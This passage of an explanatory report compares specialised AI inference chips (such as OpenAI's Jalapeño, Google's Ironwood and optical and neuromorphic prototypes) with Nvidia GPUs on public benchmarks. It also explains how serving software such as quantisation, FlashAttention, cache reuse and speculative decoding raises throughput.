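Sampling is a tiny part of a transformer's work, so eliminating it would save almost nothing. In Llama 3, sampling each token from about 128,000 candidates takes perhaps a million operations, while calculating their probabilities takes some 140 billion. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) pairs a probabilistic computer, which draws the samples, with a GPU, which runs the neural network at every step. That design suits methods that need much more sampling.

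To save more, the physical system would have to replace the neural network as well. Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, proposes training the system's connections so that its own motion turns noise into a picture. It is unclear how much energy this would take. Coles and Perarnau-Llobet (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, note that the field still lacked a theory of the resources such computing requires, and derive limits on how far a designer can reduce energy, time and error together.

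### What a prototype would have to show

The energy figures for these prototypes cover different things, so a buyer can't compare them directly with a GPU's.

| Prototype | Weights in the model | Precision | Result | Energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue flash (Feng and colleagues) | 8 billion (LLaDA) | About 15% error per weight | 62.8% on GSM8K (digital: 70.2%) | 1.59 joules per answer |
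| Optical grid (Meyer and colleagues) | About 210,000 | 11% error per matrix product | 72.0% on small photographs in ten classes | Projected, with converters |
| Optical loop (Kalinin and colleagues) | 256 to 4,096 | 9 bits | Same label as its digital simulation for 99.8% of images | Projected for a much larger machine |
| Optical cores (Lightmatter) | BERT and ResNet | 16 bits, with shared scale factors | Close to 32-bit digital | Processor package, without the host |
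| Loihi 2 (Abreu and colleagues) | 370 million | 8-bit weights | 39.8% on six language tests | Estimated from a preliminary version |

The flash cluster comes closest to running a useful language model, but its energy figure of 1.59 joules over 2.8 seconds averages only 0.57 watts across 16 chips. That figure can hardly include the digital hardware that handled attention.

Patel and Singh conclude that neuromorphic and optical computing are not yet ready for production with the largest models. A convincing prototype would have to run a whole model with billions of weights, including attention over long contexts, and match the answers of a good digital model for days without reprogramming. Its developers would need to measure the power use of the complete system, including converters, memory and host, and compare it with that of a current GPU running at the same speed per user. They would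 also have to report how long a new model takes to load.

For a 70-billion-weight model with 32 users and short contexts, a competing chip would have to use less than 0.84 joules per token, the least a B300 could use, including its host and cooling. The target is much easier for a single user with a short context, at about 17 joules per token.

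## How do specialised chips and GPUs compare in tests?

Engineers have compared a few digital inference chips with current GPUs by running whole language models on both. The most striking results are for Jalapeño, the chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. In one set of tests in August 2026, it beat Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on three open models by a factor of 1.5 to 104, depending on the measure. How much we can conclude about specialised chips from these results depends on how the tests work and what else differed between the systems.

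### How the public tests work

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the MLPerf Inference benchmark. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes it as open-source, peer-reviewed and neutral between architectures. Companies run a fixed set of models on their own systems and submit the results. In the offline test, the system receives all the requests at the start and is measured only on total throughput. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system has to answer within set time limits. StorageReview reports that 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs produced 2.49 million tokens a second on DeepSeek R1 in the offline test and 1.56 million in the server test, so the time limits reduced output by more than a third. According to NVIDIA, the same round added an interactive test with a minimum token rate five times as high.

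Each of these tests measures throughput at one speed per user. Entries also vary in size. In the September 2026 round, AMD came first on DeepSeek R1 with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's Blackwell entries had 288, according to HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Companies can also choose not to enter, as Google did in the previous round, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The September results that HardverFokusz describes all come from GPUs and one CPU. MLPerf is therefore little help in comparing GPUs with specialised chips.

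SemiAnalysis's InferenceX is more useful for comparing chips. Its standard test uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The testers repeat it with one to hundreds of simultaneous requests to see how performance changes with load, then divide throughput by power and by total cost of ownership. The recipes and logs are public, so anyone with the hardware can rerun a test. *About InferenceX* lists Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's Ironwood TPU and Jalapeño among the chips covered, but not Trainium, Cerebras or Groq.

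AgentX measures how well a system handles the repeated input of coding agents, which the standard test can't do because it uses each prompt once and then discards its KV cache. AgentX replays 393 of SemiAnalysis's recorded Claude Code sessions, in which the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In about 44% of the sessions, the main agent also starts subagents, each with its own context. To protect its staff's privacy, SemiAnalysis replaced the text with a code for each block of 64 tokens. The replay software fills the blocks with synthetic text and repeats a block wherever the original repeated it. It also keeps the pauses when the agent ran its tools, which had a median length of 3.84 seconds. The testers set the load by choosing how many sessions run at once.

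AgentX can reveal differences that the standard test misses. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have the same memory bandwidth, but the B300 has 50% more memory. Quilici and colleagues found that, when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of cache and a B200 server had room for 22 million. The gap is larger than 50% because the model's weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the B300 server's input was already in its HBM. With 196 sessions, the figure for the B200 server was 73%, and it had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory. This difference in capacity matters much less with 8,000-token prompts that never repeat.

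With speculative decoding, the full model would accept an unusual number of the small model's guesses on the synthetic text. AgentX therefore lets testers fix the number accepted, so part of the measured speed depends on how well they choose that number.

### Jalapeño against Blackwell

Jalapeño has a rated power of 700 watts, half that of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 system. Its HBM4 memory has a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B300. Shan and colleagues put the second version of the chip at 13.4 petaflops for 4-bit arithmetic. OpenAI ran the tests on the first version, which does about a fifth less work per watt.

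Jalapeño's designers divided the cores and the HBM into slices, so that each group of cores works mainly from the memory beside it. They did this to avoid moving data long distances across the chip, which Dally counts among a GPU's main uses of energy. Programmers place the weights and caches to match this layout, and the groups combine their partial results over a dedicated network.

Short paths also save time. On a GPU, starting a kernel, synchronising the cores and fetching data from memory each cause a delay that doesn't shrink when the batch is smaller. A large batch provides other work to do during these delays, but a single user's request doesn't. Jalapeño's cores reduce the delays by running whichever instructions have their data ready and by keeping recent data in a small cache. Most AI chips leave that job to software, which has to start moving data before a core needs it. This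 makes good kernels harder to plan.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, rack systems that each connect 72 B200 or B300 GPUs. The models tested are DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Throughput includes both input and output tokens, so about nine tokens are counted for each one the model generates. The table gives Jalapeño's figure first.

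| | gpt-oss 120B (GB200) | DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | Kimi K2.5 (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak tokens/s per kilowatt | 85,448 against 44,960 (1.9 times) | 19,641 against 11,781 (1.7 times) | 18,195 against 11,862 (1.5 times) |
| Highest tokens/s for one user | 1,459 against 535 | 700 against 169 | 694 against 182 |
| Shortest time for a whole request | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 1.56 s against 5.31 s |
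| Tokens/s per kilowatt at the Nvidia system's highest speed | 22,935 against 427 (54 times) | 12,258 against 118 (104 times) | 6,744 against 120 (56 times) |

### How the same curves give 1.7 and 104

On DeepSeek R1, both systems lose throughput as the operator raises the speed for each user, but they lose it at very different rates. At 169 tokens a second per user, Jalapeño still has 62% of its peak throughput, while the GB300 has 1% of its own. The ratio at that speed is therefore the ratio at the peak multiplied by 62 and divided by 1:

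1.67 × 62.4% ÷ 1.00% = 104

The GB300's 118 tokens a second per kilowatt is about what eight GPUs would achieve serving one user. A 9,000-token request that takes 5.99 seconds works out to about 1,500 tokens a second. The eight GPUs have a combined rating of 11.2 kilowatts, so that is 134 tokens a second per kilowatt. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*) estimate that each GPU costs $2.36 an hour to own and run. At that rate, serving one user this way would cost about $31 per million output tokens, so few operators would choose it.

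The ratio of 104 therefore compares a well-filled Jalapeño system with a GB300 at the limit of its range. At a slightly higher speed, the GB300 can't serve any users and the ratio is infinite. The figure still matters to a buyer who needs 169 tokens a second, because the GB300 is that inefficient at that speed in this test. For overnight batch jobs, 1.7 is the better guide. Many services fall between these two cases. On Kimi K2.5, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's lead over the next best chip at more than nine times when each user gets 100 tokens a second.

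### What else differed

Jalapeño and Nvidia's chips ran the same models with the same prompt and answer lengths. Shan and colleagues confirmed that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, so it didn't gain speed by giving worse answers. They also watched the runs in OpenAI's lab, although OpenAI supplied the numbers. But the comparison also involved several differences unrelated to specialisation.

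Jalapeño's memory is a generation newer than Blackwell's. Shan and colleagues therefore call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" and say a new custom chip ought to perform better.

Jalapeño's lead in throughput per watt also depends on which power figure is used. OpenAI divided throughput by the rated power of the chips alone. Multiplying its results by those ratings gives about 13,700 tokens a second for one Jalapeño at its peak on DeepSeek R1, and about 16,500 for one GB300 GPU. The GPU is faster, and Jalapeño leads per watt only because its rating is half as high. A site also has to power host processors and networks. Shan and colleagues put a system of 128 Jalapeños at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis puts a B300 GPU and its share of the other equipment at 1.9 kilowatts, and adding 200 watts for the GB300's higher rating gives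 2.1. With these figures, Jalapeño's lead at the peak falls from 1.7 times to about 1.4, and cooling for its racks would reduce it a little more. However, Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in these tests, so its rating overstates its use.

OpenAI tested both sides without speculative decoding. This kept the method equal, but GPU operators already use speculative decoding, and Jalapeño's software didn't yet support it. SemiAnalysis's July results for the GB300, on the same model and prompt length, reach 300 tokens a second per user, a speed that depends on such methods. A speed of 169 tokens a second would be well within the range of a GB300 set up this way, so the ratio at that speed would be far below 104. Jalapeño would still lead, though. In Shan and colleagues' own comparison, which used whole-site power and let the other chips use speculative decoding, Jalapeño beat Blackwell at almost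 every speed.

The largest gap in the evidence in August was the lack of an AgentX run. A chip can do well on single 8,000-token prompts even if its software handles long sessions badly, by losing caches it should have kept or sending a request to a chip that doesn't hold the right cache. Some AMD software that ran Kimi K3 well on short prompts was unusable on long sessions in its first week. Jalapeño's developers had also been tuning for the short test, and more than doubled throughput at some speeds in under two weeks. The test models were fairly old by then, and newer, larger models are harder to get running on a new chip.

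### Jalapeño against Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin, Nvidia's rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, is a fairer comparison for Jalapeño because it also uses HBM4 and TSMC makes both chips with the same generation of process. Nvidia was starting to ship Vera Rubin in August, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027.

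SemiAnalysis reports in its headline figures that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200, and 5 times as much per dollar, on DeepSeek R1. In the detailed results, however, 5.4 is Rubin's lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens a second per user, a speed the GB200 can't reach. Rubin's lead over Blackwell varies as much with the operating point as Jalapeño's does.

| Test | Rubin compared with | Tokens/s per user | Rubin's lead |
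|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference, September 2026 | GB300 | Set by the test | 1.95 times in throughput |
| DeepSeek R1, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | GB300 | Up to 100 | About 2 times per megawatt |
| The same | GB300 | About 200 | About 4 times per megawatt |
| The same | GB300 | 300 | 5.4 times per megawatt |
| The same | GB200 with 2025 software | 150 | About 10 times per megawatt |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 160 | Up to 30 times per megawatt |

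The cloud company CoreWeave produced the DeepSeek R1 figures for Rubin on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. The AgentX figure is NVIDIA's own and was awaiting SemiAnalysis's review. Rubin's faster memory and arithmetic can't explain a 30-fold lead. Much of the lead must therefore come from software, or from the GB300 being near the end of its range.

A newer MLCommons test, MLPerf Endpoints, also covers agents. Nvidia submitted Rubin to it in November, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. This is evidence of a large improvement on agent workloads, but it doesn't show how Rubin compares with a specialised chip.

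The best evidence for that comparison is still Shan and colleagues' analysis of DeepSeek R1. They compared Jalapeño's August results with CoreWeave's July results for Rubin, since both systems were at an early stage. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The two produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar of total cost.

These results imply that a megawatt of Jalapeño systems produces more tokens than a megawatt of Rubin systems and costs more by about the same proportion. That is plausible, because a megawatt supports about 400 Rubin GPUs by NVIDIA's figures, while rack power alone would allow up to 800 Jalapeños. Jalapeño would therefore benefit a company that has money but not enough electricity, as Shan and colleagues describe OpenAI, while one with spare electricity and a fixed budget would get about the same number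 of tokens from either chip.

Shan and colleagues expect speculative decoding to improve Jalapeño's position, because it typically cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. They also expect Rubin to improve, because its software is still immature.

### TPUs, Trainium, Cerebras and Groq

In September Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party inference results for Google's Ironwood TPU. They ran Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, at 8 bits per weight, without speculative decoding or separate chips for prefill and decode.

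| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per chip, with 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, with 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Mean time to first token, with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

At 20 tokens a second per user, Google's Ironwood TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Its throughput was only 5% higher, but the B200 cost 43% more per hour (1.05 × 1.43 = 1.50). At most per-user speeds, the TPU had lower throughput than the GPUs, and its only advantage was lower cost. The TPU cost used here assumes a large customer buying the chips from Google. At Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, the advantage over the B200 in tokens per dollar rises to 77%.

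The conditions also suited Ironwood, which can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly. Nvidia's GPUs can, and they keep the lead when they use it, although Ibarra and colleagues note some loss of quality compared with 8 bits. Using separate GPUs for prefill and decode also gave the GB300 about 30% more performance per dollar in the middle of the range. Google's software for outside customers wasn't ready to do this. The newer TPU 8i has 4-bit arithmetic, so it could do better against Nvidia.

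Published figures for Amazon's Trainium3 are much more limited. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, Amazon claims that Trainium3 has three times the throughput per chip and a quarter of the response time of Trainium2 on gpt-oss. This comparison with Amazon's previous chip doesn't show whether Trainium3 outperforms a GPU.

The evidence for Cerebras and Groq is strong on speed for a single user but weak on everything else. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* says that Cerebras serves a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server can, whatever software the server runs. Nvidia's result for Gemma 4 on Groq processors is also faster than any in the Jalapeño tests, although Gemma 4 is a smaller model. A buyer would also need to know the total output per megawatt, both at those speeds and at lower ones, where Nvidia's own curves show GPUs alone performing better.

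### How much of the lead comes from architecture?

Architecture probably matters most at the fast end of the curve. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño is 4.1 times as fast as the GB300 for one user but has only 1.9 times the bandwidth per chip. If speed rose in proportion to bandwidth and similar numbers of chips shared the model, the design and its software would account for the remaining factor of 2.1.

Newer memory probably explains even less than that calculation allows. For the model GLM-5, SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s have enough bandwidth to generate 3,047 tokens a second for one user at 4 bits per weight. The fastest result with conventional GPU software was 181, even with speculative decoding and a GB300. Most of the time goes on delays that extra bandwidth would not remove. Jalapeño's designers set out to remove them, but some come from the way GPU software works. TileRT, a program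 that runs the whole decode step as one kernel, reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200s.

At the peak, Jalapeño leads Blackwell by 1.5 to 1.9 times per kilowatt of rated power, and newer memory and manufacturing could explain much more of the lead there. Comparing Jalapeño with Rubin removes both of those differences. Per kilowatt of rated chip power, Jalapeño and the low-power version of Rubin each have about 19 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, but Jalapeño has 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth and Rubin has 11. Including the rest of each system, Jalapeño has about 12 terabytes a second per kilowatt and Rubin about 8, a ratio of 1.6. OpenAI got this extra bandwidth by building a chip with half as much arithmetic for each byte of bandwidth, which suits decode better than training. That is a gain from specialising, though a GPU maker could choose the same balance.

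The results per dollar depend mostly on price, which accounts for nearly all of Ironwood's advantage over the B200. Price also helps Jalapeño, because OpenAI pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. A competitor's lower margin saves the buyer money, but Nvidia could remove that advantage by cutting its prices.

The effect of software tuning is the hardest to separate from that of the hardware. Rubin's cost advantage over the GB200 at 150 tokens a second per user was about eight times with the GB200's 2025 software, but between 1.5 and 3 times with the July 2026 software. Software alone had therefore made the GB200 at least 2.7 times as cost-effective at that speed. That gain is larger than Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at the peak, and larger than its 1.6-fold bandwidth advantage over Rubin. Shan and colleagues attribute Jalapeño's better results mainly to faster progress on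 its software, and don't consider Nvidia's hardware inferior.

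## How much can better software get from existing GPUs?

Software gains like the GB200's come from a handful of methods. Most either cut the bytes a GPU reads for each token or produce more tokens from each byte it reads. The rest reduce the time a GPU spends waiting.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation means storing weights in fewer bits. The usual 4-bit floating-point format has only 15 distinct values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent real weights with these values, the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale factor. If a block's scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.05 becomes 3.2, which rounds to 3 and represents 3/64, or about 0.047.

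In MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples shrinks from 70 gigabytes to about 37, and the limit for one user on a B200 rises from 114 tokens a second to about 215. Measured gains are a little smaller. In SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5 with conventional software, the fastest result for one user was 181 tokens a second at 4 bits and 114 at 8 bits. Both tests used speculative decoding and almost identical GPUs.

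Using fewer bits for weights reduces memory traffic, but the arithmetic speeds up only if the inputs also use fewer bits. SGLang, an open-source inference engine (the program that schedules requests and runs the model), initially served DeepSeek V4 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs in the model's experts. According to a blog post from the PyTorch software project, an option to use 4-bit inputs as well helped most at high throughput, with negligible loss of accuracy. Using 4-bit inputs this way requires hardware units for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Nvidia's GPUs have had only since the Blackwell generation.

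### Kernels that keep data on the chip

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones. A simple program writes the resulting table of scores to HBM, reads it back to convert the scores into proportions, writes the proportions back, and reads them again to combine the values. For a prompt of 88,000 tokens, the full table has 7.7 billion entries for each attention head in each layer, which take up 15 gigabytes at two bytes each.

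FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the table:

1. The GPU loads a block of tokens, and a block of the keys and values they need, into its on-chip memory.
2. It computes the scores for that block. For each token it keeps only the largest score so far, a running total of the exponentials of the scores, and a running sum of the values weighted by them.
3. It loads the next block of keys and values. If a larger score turns up, it rescales the old totals to match.
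4. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the total.

The method gives the same answer apart from rounding. Programmers have since rewritten it for each new generation of GPU, so the remaining gains from attention kernels tend to be small where the software is mature. Quilici and colleagues describe a proposed change that replaces a generic decode kernel on AMD GPUs with a specialised one. The change raised throughput on coding sessions by 5%.

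Other parts of the model can benefit more from keeping data on the chip. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that B300 throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro tripled in less than a week. Engineers had replaced separate kernels for each expert with one large kernel and changed how they divided the experts among the GPUs. TileRT goes further and runs the whole decode step as a single kernel. At 8 bits per weight, it served one user of GLM-5 three times as fast as any conventional engine.

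### Filling the batch

Suppose a server batches four requests whose answers will be 100, 100, 100 and 500 tokens long. If it waits for the whole batch to finish before starting new requests, it runs 500 steps with four slots each and uses only 800 of the 2,000 slots. With continuous batching, the server gives a slot to the next request as soon as an answer ends.

Each request also needs memory for its KV cache, and the length of a conversation isn't known in advance. If the engine reserves space for 128,000 tokens of Llama 3 70B, each request takes about 42 gigabytes, and a B300 that also holds the weights has room for four. With paging, the engine instead allocates memory in small blocks as each conversation grows, and keeps a table of where the blocks are. If the conversations turn out to be 4,096 tokens long, nearly 150 fit. PagedAttention in vLLM, the other main open-source engine, is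 based on this idea. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) compares it with SGLang's approach.

Better scheduling can still bring large gains on long coding sessions. In SGLang, long prompts arriving in pieces took priority over users waiting for their next token. A new setting forces some decode steps between the pieces. In Quilici and colleagues' benchmark on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised output by 141%. However, the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which is too long for most live uses.

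### Reusing caches and moving them to cheaper memory

When many requests start with the same text, the engine can store that text's keys and values once. SGLang's RadixAttention arranges cached text in a tree that branches where conversations diverge. For each new request, the engine finds the longest cached match for its opening text and runs prefill only on the rest.

Tracking which input can be reused is easy to get wrong. In one test of DeepSeek V4, AMD's engine, ATOM, reused only 5.6% of its input, although it found matches for far more. The model also keeps a small cache of the most recent tokens, and ATOM discarded a match whenever that cache was missing. After a fix, it reused 96% of the input.

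When HBM fills up, the engine can move older caches to the host computer's ordinary memory. ATOM can reload a 32,000-token cache from there in about 0.32 seconds, compared with about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. When vLLM gained this ability for DeepSeek V4, output rose by 82% over recomputing caches that no longer fitted. The host needs about 1.5 to 3 times as much memory as the cache space in HBM, because it usually also stores a copy of what is in HBM.

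A cache also helps only if the next request goes to a GPU that has it. Better routing cut the time to first token from 995 to 287 milliseconds on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, according to Ben Shabat (2026), in *How I massively improved my AI inference performance without buying new hardware*.

### Speculative decoding

With few users, most of a GPU's arithmetic units are idle during decode. Speculative decoding uses these idle units. A small model, or another method that needs little computation, predicts the next *k* tokens. The full model then processes all the predictions in one pass, as in prefill, and calculates probabilities at each position. The engine tests the predictions against those probabilities and keeps the ones before the first that fails. It replaces the failed prediction with a token from the full model and discards the rest. If every prediction passes, the full model adds one more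 token. With the right test, the answers follow the same probabilities as in ordinary decoding.

Suppose each guess passes with probability *a*, independently of the others. A pass always produces one token from the full model. It produces a second if the first guess passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a full pass, the four guesses add 20% to the time and the speedup is 2.8 times. Adding more guesses soon stops helping, since even an unlimited number would yield only five tokens per pass.

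Large batches reduce the benefit of speculative decoding because they leave no arithmetic capacity idle. Checking four guesses means processing five positions per user, which takes five times the arithmetic for 3.4 times the tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter example on a B200, ignoring caches and the work of generating guesses, the extra arithmetic adds no time up to about 56 users. The gain then shrinks and disappears at about 190 users. At 280 users, speculative decoding would cut total output by a third, from 32,000 tokens a second to about 21,600.

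When the model checks four guesses at once, the chip reads each user's cache once for all five positions, so long caches delay the point at which compute becomes the limit. With more than about 4,096 tokens of context, Llama 3 70B would stay memory bound at any batch size. DeepSeek V4 has a much smaller cache, and Shan and colleagues found that speculative decoding improved its throughput several times over at a given speed per user but made results worse at the high-throughput end.

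The acceptance rate can depend on details far from the guessing itself. PyTorch describes a one-line fix to how Blackwell GPUs scaled some 8-bit numbers, after which the rate in one run rose from 0.57 to 0.70. With four guesses, the formula gives 2.2 tokens per pass at the old rate and 2.8 at the new one.

### Models with smaller caches

Sparse and compressed attention reduce the computation and memory that inference needs, but they are part of the model, so an operator has to change models to get them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support* reports that, with a million tokens of context, DeepSeek V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the KV cache, apparently compared with the previous version. With the smaller cache, the same GPU could hold about ten times as many long conversations.

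Engines may not be able to use all of this memory saving. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly uses layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary. An engine can't recover an earlier summary from a later one, so to reuse a beginning that several prompts share, it has to save summaries along the way. SemiAnalysis says vLLM saves one every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Memory use therefore still grows with length, though slowly.

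### How far the same GPUs have improved

Several benchmarks have rerun a test on the same type of GPU as its software changed. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* isolates the effect of one new engine version. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* and the cloud company Lambda report gains in the April 2026 round of MLPerf. Shan and colleagues, PyTorch and SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* followed DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release on 24 April 2026.

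| GPU and model | Period | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | December 2025 | Tokens/s per GPU, four requests at once | 1.8 times |
| GB300, DeepSeek R1 | Six months to April 2026 | Tokens/s per GPU, MLPerf server test | 2.8 times |
| B200, Llama 3.1 8B | MLPerf, April 2026 | Throughput | 1.09 times |
| B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April to 5 June 2026 | Tokens/s per megawatt, 50 tokens/s per user | 1.7 times |
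| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | Tokens/s per GPU, 40 tokens/s per user | 2.1 times |
| AMD MI355X, DeepSeek V4 Pro | First 26 days | Tokens/s per GPU | 110 times |

PyTorch's headline fivefold gain for the GB300 comes from comparing a June run that used speculative decoding with an April run that didn't. The gain was 2.6-fold at 80 tokens a second per user when both runs used it, and the table gives the gain when neither did.

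AMD's 110-fold gain started from 20 tokens a second per GPU, which was close to unusable. Its engineers replaced slow stand-in code with proper kernels and got 4-bit weights working. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B is a small dense model from 2024 that engineers had already tuned for years. So the gains are largest while a model is new, and a rate of 1.7 times in six weeks can't continue for long. But new models keep restarting the process. As recently as 4 December, NVIDIA (2026) advertised doubling throughput by tuning its packaged software for open models.

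The roofline also limits how much software can gain. For one user of GLM-5 at 8 bits, the bandwidth of eight B200s would allow about 1,520 tokens a second without speculative decoding. TileRT reaches 340 with prompts of 8,000 tokens, so better software could perhaps make it four times faster. Going beyond that would require reading fewer bytes per token, producing more tokens per pass or using a different chip.

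### The falling price of a given ability

Customers see much faster improvement than these tests show, because models improve as well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the lowest available token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

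They then tried to separate the causes of the decline. They used only open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because anyone can serve them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a decline of about 3 times a year, which they attribute to algorithms. Here "algorithms" includes better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones, as well as faster serving, so GPU owners can't use this figure to predict the gain from new serving software alone.

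Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year when models first reach the score and 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall would come from lower margins.

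Shorter reasoning explains some of the rest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. To score about 27%, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) reaches much lower figures from the listed prices of more than 3,000 models. Adjusted for quality, the price per token roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a measured fall of 0.73, though it barely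 changed the ranking of models.

### Which gains favour which chip?

Improvements that work on any chip don't change how chips rank on cost. A model half the size that answers equally well, for example, roughly halves the cost per answer on both a GPU and its rival. But such improvements reduce the savings from switching. A chip that is 30% cheaper to use saves $3 million a year on a $10 million bill, but only $300,000 if better models cut the bill to $1 million, and the work of switching is the same. Zhu's result for completed tasks suggests that many customers' bills have not fallen like this.

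Most of the serving methods are less neutral.

| Method | What the chip or its software needs |
|---|---|
| Smaller model, shorter reasoning | Nothing special, though chips that hold weights in SRAM need fewer of themselves |
| 4-bit weights and inputs | 4-bit arithmetic units, which Google's Ironwood lacks |
| Reusing and moving caches | Large memory and fast transfers to the host |
| Speculative decoding | Idle arithmetic units, and an engine that supports it for that chip |
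| Fused kernels | Engineers who write them for each chip and type of model |

Speculative decoding reduces the advantage of chips built around memory bandwidth. One user's decode step does about 2 operations per byte of weights, and checking four guessed tokens raises that to 10. A B200 can do 560 operations per byte, so the checks add almost no time. A Groq 3 chip can do only 8, so the checks take some extra time even with one user, and with four users they would lower its output. That fits one of Nvidia's arrangements, in which Groq processors guess the tokens and GPUs check them.

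When a method needs tuned code, the first chip to get that code has a temporary lead. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran well on Nvidia GPUs with vLLM and SGLang on the day of its release, and SGLang added speculative decoding there on day three. On AMD's MI355X, the first version gave each user only one or two tokens a second, and speculative decoding arrived in the fourth week. According to SemiAnalysis' *Optimizations for Agentic Workloads*, a single file delayed speculative decoding on AMD for another model, MiniMax M3. The file had separate Nvidia and AMD versions, and only the Nvidia version had the necessary interface. AMD is catching up. It could run prefill and decode on separate GPUs for MiniMax M3 from the first day, after being months behind on earlier models.

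Nvidia isn't always first either. Its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel with a fixed size of 4,096 where DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 7,168. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that would have reported the mismatch, so the engine silently produced wrong answers for over a week. On Kimi K3, which is too large for one B200 server, AMD's GPUs were well ahead of the B200 until vLLM could combine speculative decoding with splitting the model's layers between servers.

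New code can also suddenly change how GPUs rank. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM on DeepSeek V4 Pro in AgentX, measured by performance per dollar at a given response time. Then new vLLM code from Nvidia and Inferact, a company started by vLLM's developers, put the B200 ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that the B200 had already been ahead when it ran SGLang, and that AMD's ATOM still returned complete answers faster than the B200 did with vLLM. But Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM because it lacks many features.

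### Do software gains make new chips unnecessary?

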